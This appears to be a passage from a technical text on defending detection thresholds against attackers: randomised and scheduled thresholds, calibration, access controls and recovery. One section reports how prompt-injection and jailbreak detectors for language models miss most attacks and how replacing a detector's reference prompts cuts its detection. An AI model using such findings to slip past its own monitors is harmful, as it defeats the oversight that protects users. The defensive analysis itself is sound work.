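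Comparing the threshold with a fixed value instead of yesterday's largely solves the problem of gradual changes. Suppose an attacker raises the example scanner's threshold by 0.01 a day. The flag count falls by about three files a day, far less than its normal variation, and after 47 days the threshold has reached 2.8. A comparison with the approved value detects the first increase, and the decision on the reference file that scores 2.36 changes within a few days.

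None of Hong's detectors detected an error that regularly rose and fell around zero, however large it was. A comparable attack on a scanner raises the threshold to 4.0 for one hour each night and then restores it. This lets through about 19 extra harmful files a day and lowers the flag count by only about 23, and a reference test at noon does not detect the change. Submitting the two reference files at a random moment in every half hour would detect it on the first night.

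## Choosing, protecting and restoring the threshold

The cost formula for the spam filter finds the best threshold for a fixed mix of harmless and harmful inputs. Attackers who know the threshold change that mix by crafting inputs that score just below it. Game theory can help the operator choose a threshold that accounts for this response. Operators also need access controls to keep anyone from tampering with the threshold, and a recovery plan to restore it if someone does.

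### Randomising between two thresholds

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, treat the choice as a game. The defender picks a threshold $t_d$, and the attacker picks the strongest attack that would pass a threshold of $t_a$. The attack gets through if $t_a \le t_d$, and the defender then pays

$$F(t_d)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} + M(t_d)\,C_{\text{miss}}(t_d) + A\,C_{\text{miss}}(t_a).$$

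$F$ is the false-positive rate, $M$ is the miss rate for attackers who don't adapt, and $A$ is the number of adapting attackers for each one who doesn't. If the detector catches the adapting attacker, the last term disappears and the attacker incurs a penalty, such as a blocked internet address.

In an invented example, a detector blocks addresses that send password guesses too quickly, and its threshold can be 4 or 10 guesses a minute. The defender loses 6 units a day to false alarms at the lower threshold and 1 at the higher. When an attack gets through, the defender loses one unit for each guess per minute and the attacker gains the same amount. A blocked attacker loses 2 units.

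| | Attacker makes 4 guesses a minute | Attacker makes 10 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 4 | Defender pays 10, attacker gains 4 | Defender pays 6, attacker loses 2 |
| Threshold of 10 | Defender pays 5, attacker gains 4 | Defender pays 11, attacker gains 10 |

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold will match it, so the defender pays 10 at the lower threshold and 11 at the higher. Now suppose the defender uses the lower threshold with probability $q$, and the attacker knows $q$ but not which threshold is in force. The slow attack always earns 4. The fast attack earns an average of

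$$10(1-q) - 2q = 10 - 12q,$$

which is less than 4 once $q$ exceeds one half. If the defender uses the lower threshold just over half the time, the attacker does best with the slow attack. The defender then pays about 3.5 for false alarms and 4 for the attack, or 7.5 in total, which is 25% less than with the best fixed threshold.

This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to the probabilities and the attacker responds to them. If both sides choose at the same time, the result is a Nash equilibrium. The attacker then also randomises, making the fast attack half the time, and the defender's expected loss is 8.

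Lisý and colleagues computed the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria for real performance curves from a network intrusion detector. On 34 curves, randomising the threshold lowered the defender's expected cost by an average of 15% in the Stackelberg game and 9% in the Nash game, compared with the best fixed threshold. In their main examples, the attacker responded with attacks less than half as strong. But the defender had to spend 13.5% of the time at a false-positive rate of nearly 80%, which few security teams would tolerate. The study calculated these results from assumed costs and did not test attacks on the detector.

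The benefit also depends on hiding which threshold is in force. If the password guesser can see it, the defender loses 10 on half the days and 11 on the others, which is worse than always using the lower threshold. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, make the same distinction for sensor placement, analysing attackers who see the actual placement separately from those who know only the probabilities.

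An attacker can use a few test queries to find a threshold that stays fixed all day, or keep trying if the detector draws a new one for every attempt. With even odds on each attempt, the fast attack fails once on average before it succeeds, so it earns 10 − 2 = 8, twice as much as the slow one. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence against the copying of classifiers, avoids a similar problem by fixing the randomness for each input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. A malware author could get around this by changing a byte of the file. Randomising therefore suits systems where attackers are heavily penalised when caught. In the example, raising the attacker's penalty from 2 to 5 lowers the defender's loss to 7, and removing the penalty raises it to 8.

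In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the defender choose any classification rule. They find that the defender must choose at random, using only rules that put a threshold on how much the attacker would gain. For the password detector, that means a threshold on guesses per minute rather than on a score for how unusual the traffic looks. Their model assumes that both sides know how harmless users behave.

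### Thresholds that follow a schedule

A defender can also vary the threshold over time without keeping it secret. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) consider a water network where an attack does more damage when demand is high. A lower threshold detects attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. The attacker knows every threshold in advance and starts the attack at the most damaging hour.

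| | Best fixed threshold | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect an attack | 6 hours | 23 hours in the morning, 1 to 3 hours for most of the rest of the day |
| Damage from the worst attack | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 83 | 100 |
| Total loss | 182 | 139 |

The schedule allows slower detection in the morning, when an attack would do less damage, in exchange for faster detection at peak demand. Its advantage depends on the penalty for reconfiguring the detector. With a penalty of 10 units per change, the schedule reduces total loss by 24%, but at 45 or more, the best schedule is a fixed threshold. These results come from a simulation of a single day.

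A fixed schedule gives outsiders no data to poison, unlike a threshold that follows user feedback. But neither a fixed schedule nor randomising protects against an intruder who can edit the settings. Someone with write access to the password detector could set both thresholds to 1,000. A subtler intruder could lower only $q$, from 0.5 to 0.1, which would make the fast attack profitable again and raise the defender's loss to 10.5. With one draw a day, the defender would need about ten days of records to notice. Operators therefore have to protect the schedule or the probabilities as carefully as they would a single threshold.

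### When retuning helps

Retuning can repair a misplaced threshold, but it can't separate harmful inputs from harmless ones with the same scores. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found both problems in detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, then tested it on documents with hidden instructions that changed the model's task. One of the four detectors was a general language model acting as a judge.

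| Detector | AUC | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed | Attacks missed after retuning to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.42 | 40% | 69% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.63 | 15% | 69% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.59 | 3% | 97% | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 0.91 | 0.1% | 81% | – |

Retuning the threshold brought the false-positive rate of the first three detectors back to 1% but increased their misses. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless documents such high scores that the threshold had to rise almost to its maximum. These detectors need better training, since changing the threshold cannot fix them.

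Biswas attributes the judge's misses entirely to a misplaced threshold, because its scores still ranked most attacks above harmless documents. But the judge was not included in the comparison of retuned thresholds, and retuning would probably help less than this diagnosis suggests. If the scores for attacks and harmless documents followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.91 would mean a miss rate of 89% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 67% at 1% and 27% at 10%. The operator would have to accept many more false alarms to catch most of the attacks.

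Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar gap in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model break its rules. They set the threshold of a detector called MTK to give 5% false positives on curated harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, it flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the language model it was protecting. Recalibrating on real prompts lowered the rate to between 3% and 5%, but MTK then missed almost all attacks of some kinds. On Llama-3, it caught 0.2% of one kind despite an AUC of 0.92.

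A small change in the threshold can greatly change the share of attacks detected. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of the same attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The AUC does not show such jumps, so an operator can find them only by plotting the detection rate for each kind of attack at thresholds near the planned one.

Raising the threshold can make both error rates worse than intended. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies during calibration. On new kinds of tasks, it flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of another's. It also caught only one of the first model's 19 harmful replies, while the earlier threshold caught 11. Moving the thresholds in SpamBayes likewise left nearly all spam marked as unsure.

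### Calibrating on altered inputs

An operator who expects attackers to alter inputs can include altered examples in the calibration set. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on four image collections with a coverage target of 90%. They altered each calibration image by a set amount, computed the threshold as usual, and then attacked the test images at various strengths. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of strengths, so the operator doesn't have to predict the attack strength exactly.

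Altering the calibration images more strongly moves this range towards stronger attacks. If the real attack is much weaker than expected, coverage exceeds its target and the prediction sets include more wrong labels than necessary. The attacks in the experiments took a single gradient step, so an attack that searches more thoroughly might do more damage than the calibration allowed for.

The results concern coverage, but the same idea can be applied to control the malware scanner's miss rate. In the earlier example, malware authors lower their files' scores by 1.67. Calibrating on harmful files altered in the same way would lower the threshold from 2.33 to 0.66 and bring the miss rate back from 50% to 4.7%. It would also increase the number of harmless files blocked each day from 89 to about 2,290. The method accounts for changed inputs but doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit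 the calibration set.

### Protecting the threshold from being moved

Most of the measures that stop someone from moving a threshold come from ordinary computer security. NIST (2026) includes several in a draft outline of controls for predictive AI, such as least privilege, change control, integrity checks and records of where data came from. The project behind the outline explicitly covers configuration settings as well as model weights, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

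| Measure | Attack it stops | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed settings | Edits to stored thresholds and parameters | Managing keys, and outages when a check fails | Standard practice |
| Separate permissions for model and threshold | Threshold edits from an account that controls only the model, and the reverse | Slower releases | Standard practice |
| Two-person changes | Edits by one insider or through one stolen account | Delay in emergencies | Standard practice |
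| Trusted calibration data | Crafted files added by outsiders | Less data, which may not resemble live traffic | Experiments on certified calibration, standard practice for source checks |
| Limits on automatic updates | Large or fast shifts through poisoned data or false reports | Slow response to real changes | Analysis and simulations of related detectors |

**Signed settings.** The scanner rejects any settings file without a valid cryptographic signature. The signature should cover the threshold, the model and any calibration curve together, because an attacker can get the same effect by changing any of them. It should also cover a version number, or an intruder could reinstall an old file that has a valid signature and a higher threshold. When a check fails, the scanner should return to the last approved version rather than a default such as 0.5. The signing key must be kept where the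 intruder can't reach it. A signature doesn't detect poisoned data or a bit that flips in memory after the check.

No single account should be able to change both the model and its threshold. This separation gives limited protection, because anyone who can write to the model can lower its output bias, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. The people responsible for the threshold should therefore run the reference inputs after every model release.

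**Two-person changes.** Requiring a second person to approve threshold changes helps against an attacker who floods the operator with false alarms to get the threshold raised. If approval requires testing the new threshold on known malware, the approver will see how much more of it the scanner would miss. Approval can become a formality, though, and waiting for it is dangerous during an outbreak, when the threshold may need to be lowered quickly. One compromise is to let one person lower it by a limited amount for a few hours without approval.

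**Trusted calibration data.** Tehabsim and colleagues argue that calibration data are part of a detector's security configuration, but in their results, using only carefully selected examples led to two to five times the intended false alarms. A random sample of live traffic is more representative, but attackers can get files into it. The operator can limit each customer to one file and check where the highest-scoring files came from. With 1,000 files and a 1% false-alarm target, eleven crafted files would all be among the top 21 scores, so checking their sources takes little time. Checking only whether the files are harmless isn't enough, because the attacker's files can be harmless.

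Some detectors also compare each input with stored examples, which need the same protection. To test how much MTK's reference prompts affect detection on the Mistral model, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 prompts with ones resembling one kind of attack. Average detection of the other kinds fell from 47% to about 10%. An attacker with write access could make the same replacement to weaken the detector.

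**Limits on automatic updates.** The example scanner's threshold normally changes by about 0.17 between monthly calibrations. With a limit of 0.35 a month, a person would have to review about 4% of legitimate changes, but a patient attacker could still raise the threshold from 2.33 to 4.0 in five months. The threshold therefore also needs a fixed range. If it must stay between 2.0 and 2.7, an attacker who moves it can raise the miss rate to at most 9.7% or block at most 205 harmless files a day. When the threshold reaches the edge of the range, a person should find out why, because real traffic may have changed.

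When user reports adjust the threshold, a limit on how fast it can move only delays an attack if used alone, as the effect of the step size showed. Keeping the threshold within a fixed range matters more. The closest evidence comes from studies of detectors that learn from traffic, such as Kloft and Laskov's analysis of a rule that stops learning when false positives rise, but it concerns shifts in the scoring function rather than the threshold.

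### Recovering from a moved threshold

An operator who finds that someone has moved the threshold can follow five steps. These steps apply ordinary incident response to a classifier, and they are supported by practice rather than experiment.

1. **Freeze updates.** Stop all recalibration, retraining and learning from user reports, so that poisoned data can't move the threshold again. Save copies of the logs, settings, model and calibration set, and close the route the attacker used.
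2. **Restore the approved threshold.** Reinstall it together with the model it belongs to, since the same number can give different error rates on another model.
3. **Find the affected decisions.** Search the log for every decision that contradicts the approved threshold. This also catches an attacker who raised the threshold for only an hour each night.
4. **Review them.** Recall harmful files that got through, and release harmless ones that the scanner blocked.
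5. **Recalibrate.** Use data from before the attacker could first have had access, which may be long before anyone noticed the attack. Resume automatic updates only after checking the result.

Suppose someone raised the example scanner's threshold from 2.33 to 4.0 for ten days. Of the 100,000 files it checked in that time, about 5,420 scored between the two values, and 4,530 of those were harmful. The files that scored between 3 and 4 include three-quarters of the missed malware and only about 120 harmless files, so the operator could quarantine them all immediately and review them afterwards. If the scanner doesn't log scores, the operator has to rescore the files, which is possible only if the company kept copies.

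Data from before the compromise may no longer resemble current traffic, so the operator should test the new threshold on a recent sample checked by hand. The test takes about 6,400 harmless files at a 1% target, according to Berlin's formula.

#### When the scoring function is poisoned

Restoring the threshold does not help if the attacker changed the scores instead. Suppose poisoned retraining has lowered the scores of all harmful files by 1.67. The threshold is still at its approved value of 2.33, but the scanner now misses half of all malware. Lowering the threshold to 0.66 would restore the original detection rate, but the scanner would block as many harmless files as it does when the threshold is lowered to catch malware whose authors have altered it. If the poisoning instead lowered the score of a single malicious program from 5 to 0, the threshold would have to fall below 0 to catch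 it, and the scanner would block more than half of all harmless files.

The log search in step 3 fails too, because every logged decision agrees with the approved threshold. The operator has to reinstall a model from before the poisoning, rescore the stored files with it and look for decisions that change. If no clean model exists, the operator has to train one on data from before the attack and calibrate a new threshold for it.

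A threshold attack can also poison the scoring function indirectly. If the scanner trains on the files it lets through, labeling them harmless, the ten-day attack adds 4,530 mislabeled malicious files to the training data. Restoring the threshold does not remove these files, and the next retraining teaches the model to give similar malware lower scores. The operator should remove them before retraining resumes.

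All of this requires backups that are older than the attack. In the earlier example of a threshold that rises by 0.01 a day, the attacker takes 47 days to reach 2.8. A company that deletes its backups after 30 days would have no clean copy left by then.
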